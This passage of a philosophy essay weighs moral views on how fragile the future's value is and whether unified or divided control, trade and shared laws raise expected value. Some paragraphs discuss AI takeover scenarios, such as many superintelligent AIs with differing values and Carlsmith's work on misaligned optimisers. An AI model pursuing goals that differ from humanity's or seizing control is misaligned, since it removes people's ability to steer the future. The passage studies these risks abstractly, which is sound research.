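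MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise a version of this argument in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless but, as in the earlier example of aircraft, this doesn't mean that almost every likely one is. The uses that future people will probably choose are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all possible uses, and we should compare the best uses with those.

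The evidence is mixed on whether likely uses differ extremely in value. Perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too, which would make extremes rarer. But that pattern might hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream. Intuitions about trade-offs count against extreme differences. Few people would exchange ten years as good as their best moments for three days of the best possible experience and neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Anyone who thought the best possible experience was more than about 1,200 times better than those moments should accept the trade.

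Human experience may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. Our ancestors could lose all chance of reproducing in minutes, by being killed, but nothing could improve their chances as quickly. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that this is why terrible pain is easier to cause in humans than rapturous joy, and that other beings might feel joys as intense as our worst pains. They see even less evidence about how much better the best outcomes could be if knowledge or beauty is valuable in itself. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about whether the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than the average of nearly all other likely uses.

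Linear views can be fussy even if that claim is false. A future is not mostly great if it uses resources at a tenth of the best efficiency. Suppose that the efficiency of likely uses is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and that the best feasible future devotes everything to a use at the 99.99th percentile. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average use is about 18% as efficient as the best. With a standard deviation of 1, the figure is 4%, and with 2 it is 0.4%. In all three cases, a future that mixed many such uses would fall well short of mostly great. So the claim that linear views are fussy is fairly secure, but nobody knows whether an ordinary mixture of uses would lose four fifths of the value or nearly all of it, and this matters a great deal for how much value pluralistic control would give up.

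Some utilitarians might not value resources linearly. They might devote everything to a small chance of creating infinite value, or to bargaining with distant civilisations that control far more resources than we do. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this possibility but say such a view would still be fussy, because it would require the future to pursue a very specific and unusual project.

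### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. Common-sense utopia occupies only one of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so even if it used its resources in the best way, the gamble would be about 10¹⁷ times better. This ranking seems fanatical whether or not one would actually take the gamble.

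The obvious remedy is to put a ceiling on value, but this also has a drawback. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Some theories are reckless, meaning that people should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. Some are timid, meaning that people may pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the rest, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A ceiling on value avoids recklessness but makes a theory timid.

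A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing either. The most natural version limits the value of the universe as a whole. Leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains many other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the value of further improvements would barely diminish.

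For example, suppose the value of the universe is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the total amount of good in it, and humanity can add at most 0.000001 to x. Using half of its resources then achieves 50.00001% of the difference humanity could make, so value is practically linear in the resources used. If humanity could add 10 to x instead, half of its resources would achieve 99.3% of the possible difference.

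Something similar happens to views that don't look like sums. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), study average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. Suppose one option creates 100 lives at welfare level 6, and another creates 10 lives at level 10. If nobody else exists, the ten lives give the higher average. But if other people exist and their welfare averages 5, the hundred lives exceed that average by a total of 100 × 1 = 100, and the ten lives by 10 × 5 = 50. Once there are more than 80 other people, the hundred lives produce the higher overall average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, in general, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank options by adding up how far each new life is above or below the background average.

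If the universe contains enough beings who matter morally, a ceiling on its total value therefore does almost nothing to widen the target. If humanity is alone, the ceiling could widen it considerably. With a ceiling, the value of settling a galaxy depends on whether aliens exist somewhere we can never reach. This is odd, and many philosophers count it as a reason to prefer linear views.

### A limit on humanity's contribution

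The other option is to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, only what happens inside our bubble matters, however many others there are. If the limit is very high, the view is still linear in practice. If the limit is low enough for a common-sense utopia to come close to it, a large civilisation can make up for inefficiency with scale. Even at a billionth of the best efficiency, 10²² star systems would produce as much good as ten trillion at the best efficiency.

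So far this looks easygoing, but a view of this kind also needs a rule for combining good things with bad ones. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, in units that cancel one for one at small scales. Let v be a function that rises towards a ceiling. There are two natural rules:

- Separate aggregation applies the ceiling to goods and bads individually and then adds the results: v(g) + v(−b).
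- Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies the ceiling: v(g − b).

The table uses one simple function for goods, v(x) = 1 − 0.4ˣ, with bads mirroring goods. One unit of good is a star system's worth of common-sense utopia, which scores 0.6 by itself.

| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of good, no bads | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.40 | 1.00 |
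| 10²² star systems, all good except one | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| A million galaxies of good, a million of bad | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus one star system of common-sense utopia | 0.00 | 0.60 |

On separate aggregation, one bad star system in 10²² is enough to prevent a mostly-great future. The value of the goods has reached its ceiling, so further good adds nothing, while the first unit of bad counts almost in full. One part in 10²² is equivalent to four millionths of a cent out of a total world wealth of $400 trillion. The tolerable share is smaller still if bads weigh more than goods, or if their disvalue has no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that these views are fussy too, because a mostly-great future requires a civilisation almost completely free of bads.

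The result is less strange than it sounds when stated as a fraction. A star system's worth of bads means suffering that would cancel out the happiness of a hundred billion people at any one time, and it isn't absurd to think that so much suffering would leave a future far from ideal. How demanding the view is depends on what counts as one bad thing. If the unit is a whole life, a civilisation where everyone sometimes suffers but nobody's life is bad on balance contains no bads, but if the unit is a moment, even toothaches add up across 10²² star systems. OscarD, who commented on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, found separate aggregation implausible partly because nothing seems to settle whether to count moments, lives or galaxies.

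### Testing the easygoing family

Joint aggregation with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution is the only family of theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept as probably easygoing. They have three main reasons to doubt these theories, though none proves them false.

One of these problems is called scale tipping, and the last two rows of the table illustrate it. A future with a million galaxies of horror and a million of happiness is worth no more than extinction. Adding one happy star system makes it mostly great. It seems wrong for such a tiny change to matter so much.

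A defender could answer that the added star system is a complete common-sense utopia, which on this view already has most of the value a future can have, and that it seems tiny only when compared with things that cancel each other out. Anyone who accepts that goods can fully compensate for bads, and that common-sense utopia is mostly great, has to expect a result like this. But most people would surely be less confident in those two claims after seeing what they imply together.

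OscarD proposed a different rule that avoids scale tipping by multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number that levels off as the number grows. Adding one happy star system to a vast population then barely changes the average, so the future's value barely changes. MacAskill agreed that this works and credited the basic idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Even if a tenth of a huge population had lives as bad as everyone else's were good, the future would keep 80% of its value under this rule.

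However, once the population is large, value on this rule is proportional to average welfare, and extra people can't make up for mediocre lives. If the best possible lives are a hundred times better than those in common-sense utopia, common-sense utopia scores at most 0.01. The rule is easygoing only if welfare has a fairly low ceiling, so the uncertainty about fat tails applies here too.

Another problem affects every view that puts a ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Such views can conflict with stochastic dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example that one can adapt to humanity as a whole. A fair coin decides whether the rest of the universe contains 10 units of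 value or none. Humanity can choose between two plans:

| | Rest of universe: 10 | Rest of universe: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value under plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Total value under plan B | 10 | 20 + x |
| Humanity's contribution under A | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's contribution under B | 0 | 20 + x |

For the universe as a whole, plan A offers an even chance of 10 or 20. Plan B offers an even chance of 10 or x, where x is more than 20, so plan B dominates. But if a contribution of 10 gets more than halfway to the ceiling, plan A is better on the bounded view however large x is, because plan B has only a 50% chance of contributing anything.

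How serious this conflict is depends on what one wants from a theory of value. Greaves and colleagues argue that preferences like these cannot be purely benevolent, because they are not simply preferences for a better world. They do not conclude that the preferences are morally inappropriate, since benevolence may not be the only thing that matters. Someone who thinks humanity has a special responsibility for its own part of the universe might accept the conflict. But this person can no longer claim to be measuring how good the world is from an impartial point of view, which is what the argument about fragile value is supposed to be about.

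*Better difference-making views* considers two possible repairs. The first compares options by their sorted outcomes, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the world. The second stops using inaction as the fixed point of comparison. Most versions of the second repair make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. They can also favour risky bets even more than ordinary expected value does, which would be awkward for people who adopted a ceiling to avoid such bets.

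The last problem concerns very bad futures. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. Ten times as many of these beings would plausibly be about ten times as bad, and nothing seems to stop the badness from growing further. If bads have no lower limit but goods have a low upper limit, the worst future, with all 10²² star systems devoted to suffering, is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gives the worst future a probability above one in 10²² should then expect human survival to be bad overall, and nobody could reasonably be confident that the probability is lower. This conclusion might not follow if aliens would otherwise settle our region and do worse.

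A theory that caps the value of goods can avoid leaning towards extinction by also setting a lower limit on bads, but extra suffering then hardly counts near that limit. On joint aggregation, someone in a terrible world could favour a gamble with an even chance of adding endless suffering or adding enough good to outweigh what already exists. Separate aggregation has a similar problem, since a small amount of good could justify adding vast amounts of further suffering. So the trouble comes from the ceiling on goods, and joint aggregation is no worse here than separate aggregation.

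These are serious problems, but Beckstead and Thomas's result means that every alternative has serious problems too. Linear views are reckless, which many people find as hard to accept as anything in this list. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that easygoing views are unlikely to be right, which seems fair. Easygoing views form a narrow family and have several problems that linear views avoid, but someone who is more certain that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than of any abstract principle could reasonably keep an easygoing view.

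For that person, though, the upside of unified control is small, because a shared future that resembled common-sense utopia would have most of the value. If they also think there is no limit to how bad a future can be, they should choose between kinds of control almost entirely by which makes vast suffering less likely.

### Views outside the classification

Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly. They consider these views fussier than bounded views, and less plausible because they are non-separable like bounded views and fanatical like linear ones. But such views can be much less fussy than linear ones.

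Suppose the value of humanity's contribution grows with the logarithm of 1 plus the number of star systems put to ideal use, scaled so that using all 10²² scores 1. Common-sense utopia then scores only about 0.014, but one well-run galaxy scores 0.53, which is mostly great, and using everything at a millionth of the best efficiency scores 0.73. Even on separate aggregation, bads would have to make up about one part in 10¹¹ to prevent a mostly-great future. That limit is still strict, but it is a hundred billion times looser than the earlier one. This view might be an attractive middle position for someone who shares the easygoing liberal's doubts about scale but isn't convinced that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal.

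The argument for a narrow target also doesn't apply to views that leave some pairs of prospects unranked, because its scale requires a ranking of every pair. In a footnote, *No Easy Eutopia* calls this requirement a very substantive assumption that needs further work. Suppose someone can't rank a universe of blissful but passive minds against a smaller society with friendship and achievement. Offered a gamble between the blissful universe and extinction, they might prefer the smaller society if the chance of the blissful universe is below 20%, and the gamble if that chance is above 90%. In between, they might think neither option is better, without thinking them equal. If the blissful universe is a best feasible future, the smaller society has no single value on the scale, and there is no answer to whether it is mostly great.

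Someone who can't rank every pair of futures may hold a view that is neither fussy nor easygoing. They then can't say whether sharing control loses most of the achievable value. The objection from stochastic dominance also needs restating for them. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives counterexamples to the usual principle in cases where values are incommensurable or infinite, although Russell thinks the idea behind it is sound. Incompleteness is only a limited escape, since most people who can't rank every pair of futures can still rank many of them. Someone might be unsure how to compare two splendid civilisations but sure that either is far better than a society that stays in one solar system.

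Some moral views reject adding up benefits across people. On the most radical of these, futures have no impartial value, and morality concerns only what people owe to one another. There is then no impartial value to measure in step 1 of the argument against pluralistic control. On this view, people who will never exist have no complaint about an empty galaxy, and a ruler who promised to fill it with bliss would have no claim on anyone's support.

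Less radical views that reject aggregation still rank outcomes. They remove the demand for cosmic scale but can impose other strict demands. If a future is only as good as its worst life, a single miserable person among 10²² star systems would spoil it. Rüger (2020) argues in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* that people sceptical of adding up benefits should be egalitarians. If he is right, they have reason to object to a rich and free society in which some groups live far better than others.

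### A low score for a wonderful future

Whatever the right view is, saying that a future has a tiny fraction of the best future's value can make it sound barren. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a 2026 online discussion, Moorhouse described this as a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill measure value. A future can score almost 0 on their scale and still be far better than the present world. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far.

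This is right, and it should make people wary of describing the results of pluralistic control as nearly worthless. But it doesn't show that the low scores are mistaken, since they only compare a future with the best one. Anyone who thinks such a future is too wonderful to trade for a small chance of the best has a stronger objection, because they reject the linear view and give that future a higher score.

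In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse also listed some optimistic positions that he thinks are "not totally doomed". Only one of them is easygoing about value itself. People who hold this view want their own corner of the universe to go as they wish and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant. They could be satisfied with very little, which helps when many groups share the universe. But they still face a mild form of the problem with separate aggregation, because they need everyone else, across billions of galaxies, to avoid what they find repugnant. Moorhouse's other examples rely on trade or on people's values converging, which would make a narrow target easier to hit without making it wider.

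Another participant, Rafael, accepted that most plausible views are fussy but questioned the picture of a voyage to a small island. He preferred to think of society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters. He asked why we shouldn't improve the ship and settle for somewhere very good if we will probably miss the island anyway.

Moorhouse answered that nobody has to take the course that maximises the chance of a great future. He said that centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it decides well, for example, might maximise that chance but still have a lower expected value than other strategies. He was also sympathetic to refusing a desperate gamble even if it had the highest expected value. In practice, he hoped that aiming for the best futures and steadily improving ordinary ones would lead to similar actions, and he noted that concentrated power looks bad for both.

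Rafael replied that the two aims can conflict. He cited the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the best nearby improvement sometimes leads away from the ideal. Sharing power could be an example if it reliably leads to good futures but rules out the best ones. Whether this is so depends on how much of the best futures' value a divided future would contain.

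## What happens when control is divided and nobody trades

Suppose many people divide the reachable universe among themselves, and each does as they like with their own part. They make no deals and don't interfere with one another. A minority of them have the right values. The value of the future then depends on how much of the universe goes to that minority.

Call their share s, and let V(s) be the value of the resulting future, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. Suppose also that a fraction p of the candidates for power have the right values. If a lottery gives everything to one candidate, the expected value of the future is

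p × V(1) + (1 − p) × V(0).

If the lottery instead gives equal parts to a very large number of candidates, the share that goes to people with the right values will be very close to p. The future will then be worth about V(p).

### One draw or many

Which of these is larger depends on the shape of V. If V is a straight line, twice the share brings twice the value. Each further portion adds less than the one before if V is concave, and more if V is convex. The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* similarly sorts decision-makers by how good an outcome they could get from a given quantity of resources. The table gives one example of each shape, with p = 0.01, V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1.

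| Number of people in power | Expected value if V(s) = s | If V(s) = √s | If V(s) = s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.00011 |
| Very many | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Dividing control doesn't change the future's expected value with the straight line. It makes that value ten times as high with the square root and a hundredth as high with the square.

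The formulas and the 1% figure are only illustrative, but the reasoning behind them comes from an online exchange. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, summarised their essay *Convergence and Compromise*, which warns that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. A commenter, Oscar, thought the warning was correct, but possibly for the wrong reason. A small group drawn at random is more likely to contain nobody with the right views, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who have them, so a smaller group only increases the variance. Oscar added that higher variance is still bad in expectation if people with the right views having 10% of the power is less than ten times as good as their having 1%, which he took to be MacAskill and Moorhouse's view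 because of trade and compromise. They replied that this was the argument they had meant to make.

Without trade, and on a linear view, dividing control nearly removes the chance of a near-best future but leaves the expected value unchanged, as in the toy model of the distant galaxies. A single controller has a 1% chance of producing a near-best future. With ten independently chosen people in power, at least nine must have the right values, and the chance of that is about one in 10¹⁷. Even a mostly-great future requires at least five of the ten to have them, which has a chance of about one in 40 million. This is offset by a higher chance that at least one person has the right values, which is about 10% with ten people in power and 63% with a hundred.

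Someone who thinks that value is extremely fragile therefore has no reason yet to prefer unified control. Fragility makes p small, which lowers the expected value of unified and divided control equally.

The result also holds when people's values are partly right. Suppose we score each person's use of their part of the universe from 0 to 1, according to how good the future would be if everything were used that way. On a linear view, a divided future is worth the average of these scores, which is also the expected value of giving control to one person chosen at random. For example, if thousands of people each drew the five factors of the earlier model for their own part, the whole would almost certainly be worth about 0.05, the average for a single draw.

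The result also holds if people with the wrong values produce something better or worse than nothing. If a universe they controlled entirely would be worth −0.2, both arrangements have an expected value of 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.2, or about −0.19. The result does depend on each part being worth the same whatever happens in the others.

### Which moral views bend the line

Division looks far better than this on some of the views in the last section. On the logarithmic view, ideal use of 1% of the star systems is worth about 0.91, so a divided future is about ninety times better in expectation than one under a controller with a 1% chance of being right. A view with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution has a similar effect, if enough good can make up for the bad.

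That condition is important. The reply to Oscar points out that reasonable views that give goods diminishing value are usually more sensitive to bads. If some holders of power would create terrible things, adding more holders might increase the expected amount of bad in much the same way as it increases the expected amount of good.

To see when this reverses the result, suppose that 1% of candidates would fill their part with good, 1% would fill theirs with harm, and the rest would do nothing of moral importance. Let g and b be the shares of the universe that go to good and to harm. Two ways of valuing the result give opposite verdicts:

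| Value of the future | One controller | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| √g − 2√b | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| √g − 2b | −0.01 | 0.08 |

In the first row, a little harm does a lot of damage and further harm adds less, so division makes the future ten times worse. In the second, harm counts in proportion to its amount, so division leaves the expected damage unchanged while multiplying the value of the good. Giving harm extra weight therefore reverses the case for division only if the first small amounts of harm also do most of the damage, as they do on views that cap goods and bads separately.

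It is harder to find a plausible moral view on which V curves upwards, so that the second half of the universe would be worth more than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse set such views aside as very implausible, partly because they imply that a high risk of extinction could be worth accepting in return for settling space only slightly faster.

There might also be a practical reason for an upward bend, since some valuable projects may need a minimum amount of resources. But this probably matters little at cosmic scale. If eight billion people divided 10²² star systems equally, each would have over a trillion. Even if the best use of matter were something the size of a planet, each person could build it many times over. Nobody could build a project that needed half the universe, but on a linear view large regions contribute their value separately, so nothing that large should be necessary.

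A threshold can favor either divided or concentrated control. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future shaped by one superintelligent AI with a future shaped by many. They suppose that each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single AI then gives humanity a 10% chance of a safe outcome, whereas in a large population about 10% of the AIs will share humanity's values. They think having many AIs is probably better, because humanity may survive as long as a "critical mass" of them share its values, although lasting conflict between AIs could change this.

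Their conclusion depends on how large the critical mass is. If 5% is enough, division turns a 10% chance of safety into near certainty, but if 20% is needed, division reduces that chance to almost none. Their conclusion is also about human safety, a much lower standard than a near-best future. A world where a tenth of the AIs protect humanity could be quite safe and still contain only a small part of its potential value.

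### When nobody in power has the right values

The table assumes that people with the wrong values achieve nothing, whether one of them has power or many do. This assumption matters a lot because, when p is 0.01, these people get 99% of the universe under divided control. Suppose one controller with the wrong values would produce a future worth 0, but many such people together would produce one worth 0.05. Even on a linear view, divided control would then have an expected value of about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for a single controller.

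In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether many optimisers with the wrong values would be any better than one. He imagines an evaluator and many powerful agents whose values all differ at least slightly from the evaluator's, even after reflection. Multipolar value fragility is the claim that if these agents optimise intensely for what they value, the future will be worth very little by the evaluator's standards. Nobody with exactly the evaluator's values has any power in this case, so the claim is about V(0).

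Carlsmith considers two arguments for it. The first is that sophisticated agents might bargain until they act like a single agent with a blend of their values. If pursuing slightly wrong values is disastrous, pursuing a slightly wrong blend should be too. Carlsmith thinks we would need separate evidence to predict that real agents would bargain this way. The second argument applies when agents don't trade. Suppose one agent fills its region with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. To someone who sees no value in any of these, the mixture is no better than a universe of paperclips.

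Carlsmith notices that people nevertheless tend to worry less about fragile value when many agents share power, and he looks for a good reason. One possible reason is that they expect one of the many to share their values, but the claim is about what happens when nobody does, and on a linear view p already includes the small chance of a match. Another possible reason is that rivals keep each other from getting the last few per cent of what they want, which may be where the extreme optimisation happens, but Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example. He also points out that the most an agent can get always depends on its options, so an agent with rivals can still optimise as hard as its situation allows.

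He is more interested in the idea that agents who live together, rather than just retreating to their own territory, might produce something healthier than any of them would alone. He isn't sure why the result should be better by the standards of someone who has no part in it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the essay, suggested some reasons. If a single mind's values are a bit off, nobody outside can correct it. Many minds are less likely to overlook the same thing. They also have reason to reward each other for considerate behaviour, and much of what people value is considerate in this sense. Cotton-Barratt concluded that value is only "kind of fragile" and that several attempts therefore help a good deal.

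This seems right for people who share a society. But the pressure to be considerate mainly protects those who can reward or punish others. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups organised and spoke up for themselves, which chickens can't do. Digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't do it either. And if each holder of power has a separate group of galaxies, neither correction nor social pressure will reach very far.

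In another reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett notes that an entirely selfish person has very different values from the rest of the world, which is billions of times more powerful. Yet others usually leave that person alone, and the person does fairly well with a tiny share of the world's resources. Barnett hopes that powerful AIs with the wrong values would treat humans similarly.

His example shows why sharing power suits people with modest wants, but it doesn't refute multipolar value fragility. The selfish person has a little power and needs only a house and an income, so V is steeply concave for them. But if the universe's value is linear in resources, a billionth of the resources produces only a billionth of the value.

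Carlsmith also suggests that agents might be "nice", meaning that they intrinsically care how well things go by other agents' standards. Even a little niceness could make a future much better for someone who is easy to satisfy. On a linear view, niceness gives divided control no advantage unless living alongside others makes people nicer. If the average candidate would give 2% of their resources to the best uses, those uses get 2% in expectation when one randomly chosen candidate controls everything, and about 2% when many candidates share control.

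So a group of separate landowners with the wrong values probably isn't much better than one of them. A group that has to live together may well be better, and if p is small, even a modest improvement could matter more than what the few people with the right values contribute.

### Better controllers and similar crowds

The lottery assumes that a controller is exactly as likely to have the right values as anyone else. Suppose instead that the chance is q. With V(0) at 0 and V(1) at 1, unified control has the higher expected value if q is greater than V(p). When p is 0.01, this sets very different standards on different views:

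- If V(s) = s, any q above 1% will do.
- If V(s) = √s, q must exceed 10%.
- On the logarithmic view, q must exceed about 91%.
- If V(s) = s², a q of just over 0.01% is enough.

On a linear view, unified control is better than divided control if the controller is even slightly better than average, but not if the controller is slightly worse. A later section covers the evidence on which is more likely. The minimum q needed to favour unified control rises quickly if a bad controller would do more damage than bad holders in a divided world. Suppose a controller with the wrong values would produce a future worth −0.1, while the wrong holders in a divided world still produce nothing. Even on the linear view, q would then have to exceed 10%.

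The comparison also assumes that the people who share power have independent values, which is least realistic when there are few of them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a small group that seizes power will probably be close-knit and share a background, as colleagues at one AI company would. If a thousand people fall into ten blocs, each with uniform values, they are equivalent to ten independent people. On the square-root view, this lowers the expected value from 0.099 to 0.031. On the linear view, the expected value is still 0.01, but the outcome is much less predictable than it would be with a thousand independent people.

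Reflection might weaken such blocs. Oscar also described reflection as a random walk, in which people start from the same point and wander independently through possible views. Their average distance from the start grows with the square root of time, and the average distance between any two of them is about 1.4 times as large. On this picture, colleagues who reflect separately will eventually disagree about a great deal. The authors agreed that the pattern would also hold in more dimensions. But a group that reflects together, or commits itself to its present views, would not spread out this way.

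Large populations can also have correlated values if something about morality eventually convinces nearly everyone. Suppose there is a 5% chance that reflection would lead 95% of people to the right values and move them to act on them, and a 95% chance that it would do so for only 0.1%. A single controller chosen at random then has about a 4.8% chance of having the right values. A divided future has a 5% chance of being near-best, because in the favourable case people with the right values control 95% of the universe. On a linear view, both arrangements have an expected value of about 0.048. Dividing control therefore removes the chance of a near-best future only if people's values would remain independent. If their values would mostly converge or mostly fail to, sharing power hardly lowers even that chance.

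The share in good hands could also grow beyond p. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the possibility that people with impartial concern for the future will save more than others and so own a growing share. If their wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a 1% share would become half of the total in about 230 years. Under a single controller with the wrong values, nobody else could gain a larger share this way.

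This would be an advantage of division, but the authors doubt it would be enough. Patient people may have selfish or misguided goals. Whoever settles space first may also take nearly everything worth having before slow saving could make a difference. In such a race, the right people might end up with less than p, since the resources would go to those most willing and able to grab them.

### Choices that bind everyone

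The strongest reason to doubt the equality is that people can't divide some decisions the way they can divide land. A society may need a single answer to whether digital minds are property, whether they can vote, and which experiences or ways of life are legal. The majority's laws could then prevent someone with the right values and 1% of the universe from using even that 1% well.

Suppose that one law on digital minds applies everywhere, and that the chance of getting the right law equals the share of power held by people with the right values. If the law is right, they achieve the full value of their own part. If it is wrong, they achieve only a tenth of it. Other people's parts are worth nothing under either law. The expected value of a divided future is then

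V(s) = s × [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)] = 0.1s + 0.9s².

When s is 0.01, this is about 0.0011. A single controller chosen at random still yields 0.01 in expectation, because a controller with the right values would also enact the right law. Unified control is therefore about nine times better, even though the moral view is linear. If the wrong law destroyed all the value, the formula would reduce to s², the convex case in the first table.

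Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to the way most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on some of the best goods that money can buy. If the best uses of resources are much better than the next best, banning them could prevent most of what the minority would have achieved, even if the minority kept all its property.

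However, people don't need the right values overall to get one law right. Many who would waste their own galaxies might still vote to protect digital minds. Suppose that a good future depends on getting five shared laws right, and that each person has a 40% chance of being right about each, independently of the other laws and of other people. A single controller chosen at random gets all five right about 1% of the time, while a majority vote in a large population almost always gets all five wrong. If each person's chance is 60%, the single controller gets all five right about 8% of the time, and the majority almost always gets all five right.

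So common decisions greatly magnify whatever tendency people already have. This favours unified control where most people are mistaken, and divided control where most people are right. People's actual errors are also less independent than in this example. Nearly every country permits factory farming, for instance, so adding more voters would not have helped on that question.

A single person could also make a choice for everyone without any law. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers "destroyers", who would wreck the whole future if they could, for example by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. It makes a wild guess that somewhere between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million is a destroyer. A group of 10,000 independent holders of power would have a 63% chance of including at least one at the higher rate, and a 0.01% chance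 at the lower rate. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because the others would probably see the danger and prevent it.

A society's members can partly choose how much they have to decide in common. Distant galaxies could have different laws on digital minds, which would bring V closer to a straight line and protect a minority with better values from the majority's mistakes. But different laws would also protect owners who mistreat the minds in their own galaxies, and people with the right values might be the first to insist on a law that applied everywhere.

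## How trade, shared projects and threats change the result

On a linear view, one randomly chosen controller and a large crowd have the same expected value if everyone uses their own share and makes no deals. Deals can change this, because a minority with the right values may end up with far more of the universe than it started with by exchanging resources with people who want different things.

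### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and that she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made their sacrifice alone, but each thinks the other's makes it well worth it.

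Even opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

Each party compares a possible trade with what would happen without it, which Ord calls the default. Sometimes no simple option is better than the default for both. For example, two people might achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone than join the other's. They can toss a coin to decide whose project they both work on, or one can join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity chosen by the person who joins.

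Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia, and a few are total utilitarians. The majority can take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the utilitarians, losing almost nothing it cares about. If one person in 10,000 is a utilitarian and everyone starts with an equal claim on every galaxy, this deal raises the utilitarians' share from 0.01% to almost 100%.

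People can benefit from trade when they differ in patience or caution, as well as in location. An impatient group could get some resources sooner by giving up more later. A cautious group could swap its claim on a distant galaxy, which aliens might already occupy, for a star system near home.

The timing of the deal matters too. People who still lack things they badly want may accept those things in a deal, but once they are very rich they may want more and more of something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine the bargaining happening before people settle space widely, so the parties would trade claims to places nobody has reached.

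Trust is the main practical obstacle today. Victoria has to trust that Paul will really stop eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Ord thinks contracts can help with the first problem but not the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts iron-clad and negotiation very easy, but even an iron-clad contract wouldn't prove what someone would have done without it.

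Ord also argues that moral trade would probably make the world better by the standards of the correct view, even if nobody held it, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. This is less reassuring if value is fragile, because people whose views are close to the truth can still aim for a future that lacks most of the achievable value. On a fussy view, how well trade turns out depends heavily on whether any of the people trading have the right values.

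### When both sides want everything

The utilitarians did well because nobody else wanted the distant galaxies. If two groups both have linear values, each wants every galaxy, so one can gain resources only at the other's expense. Both groups can still benefit if their values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good.

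Using the hybrid can at most double what each group gets. If two groups each control half the universe and don't trade, each gets 0.5 by its own standards, where 1 is the maximum. If they use the hybrid everywhere and it scores h on both views, each gets h, so the deal is worthwhile only if h is above 0.5.

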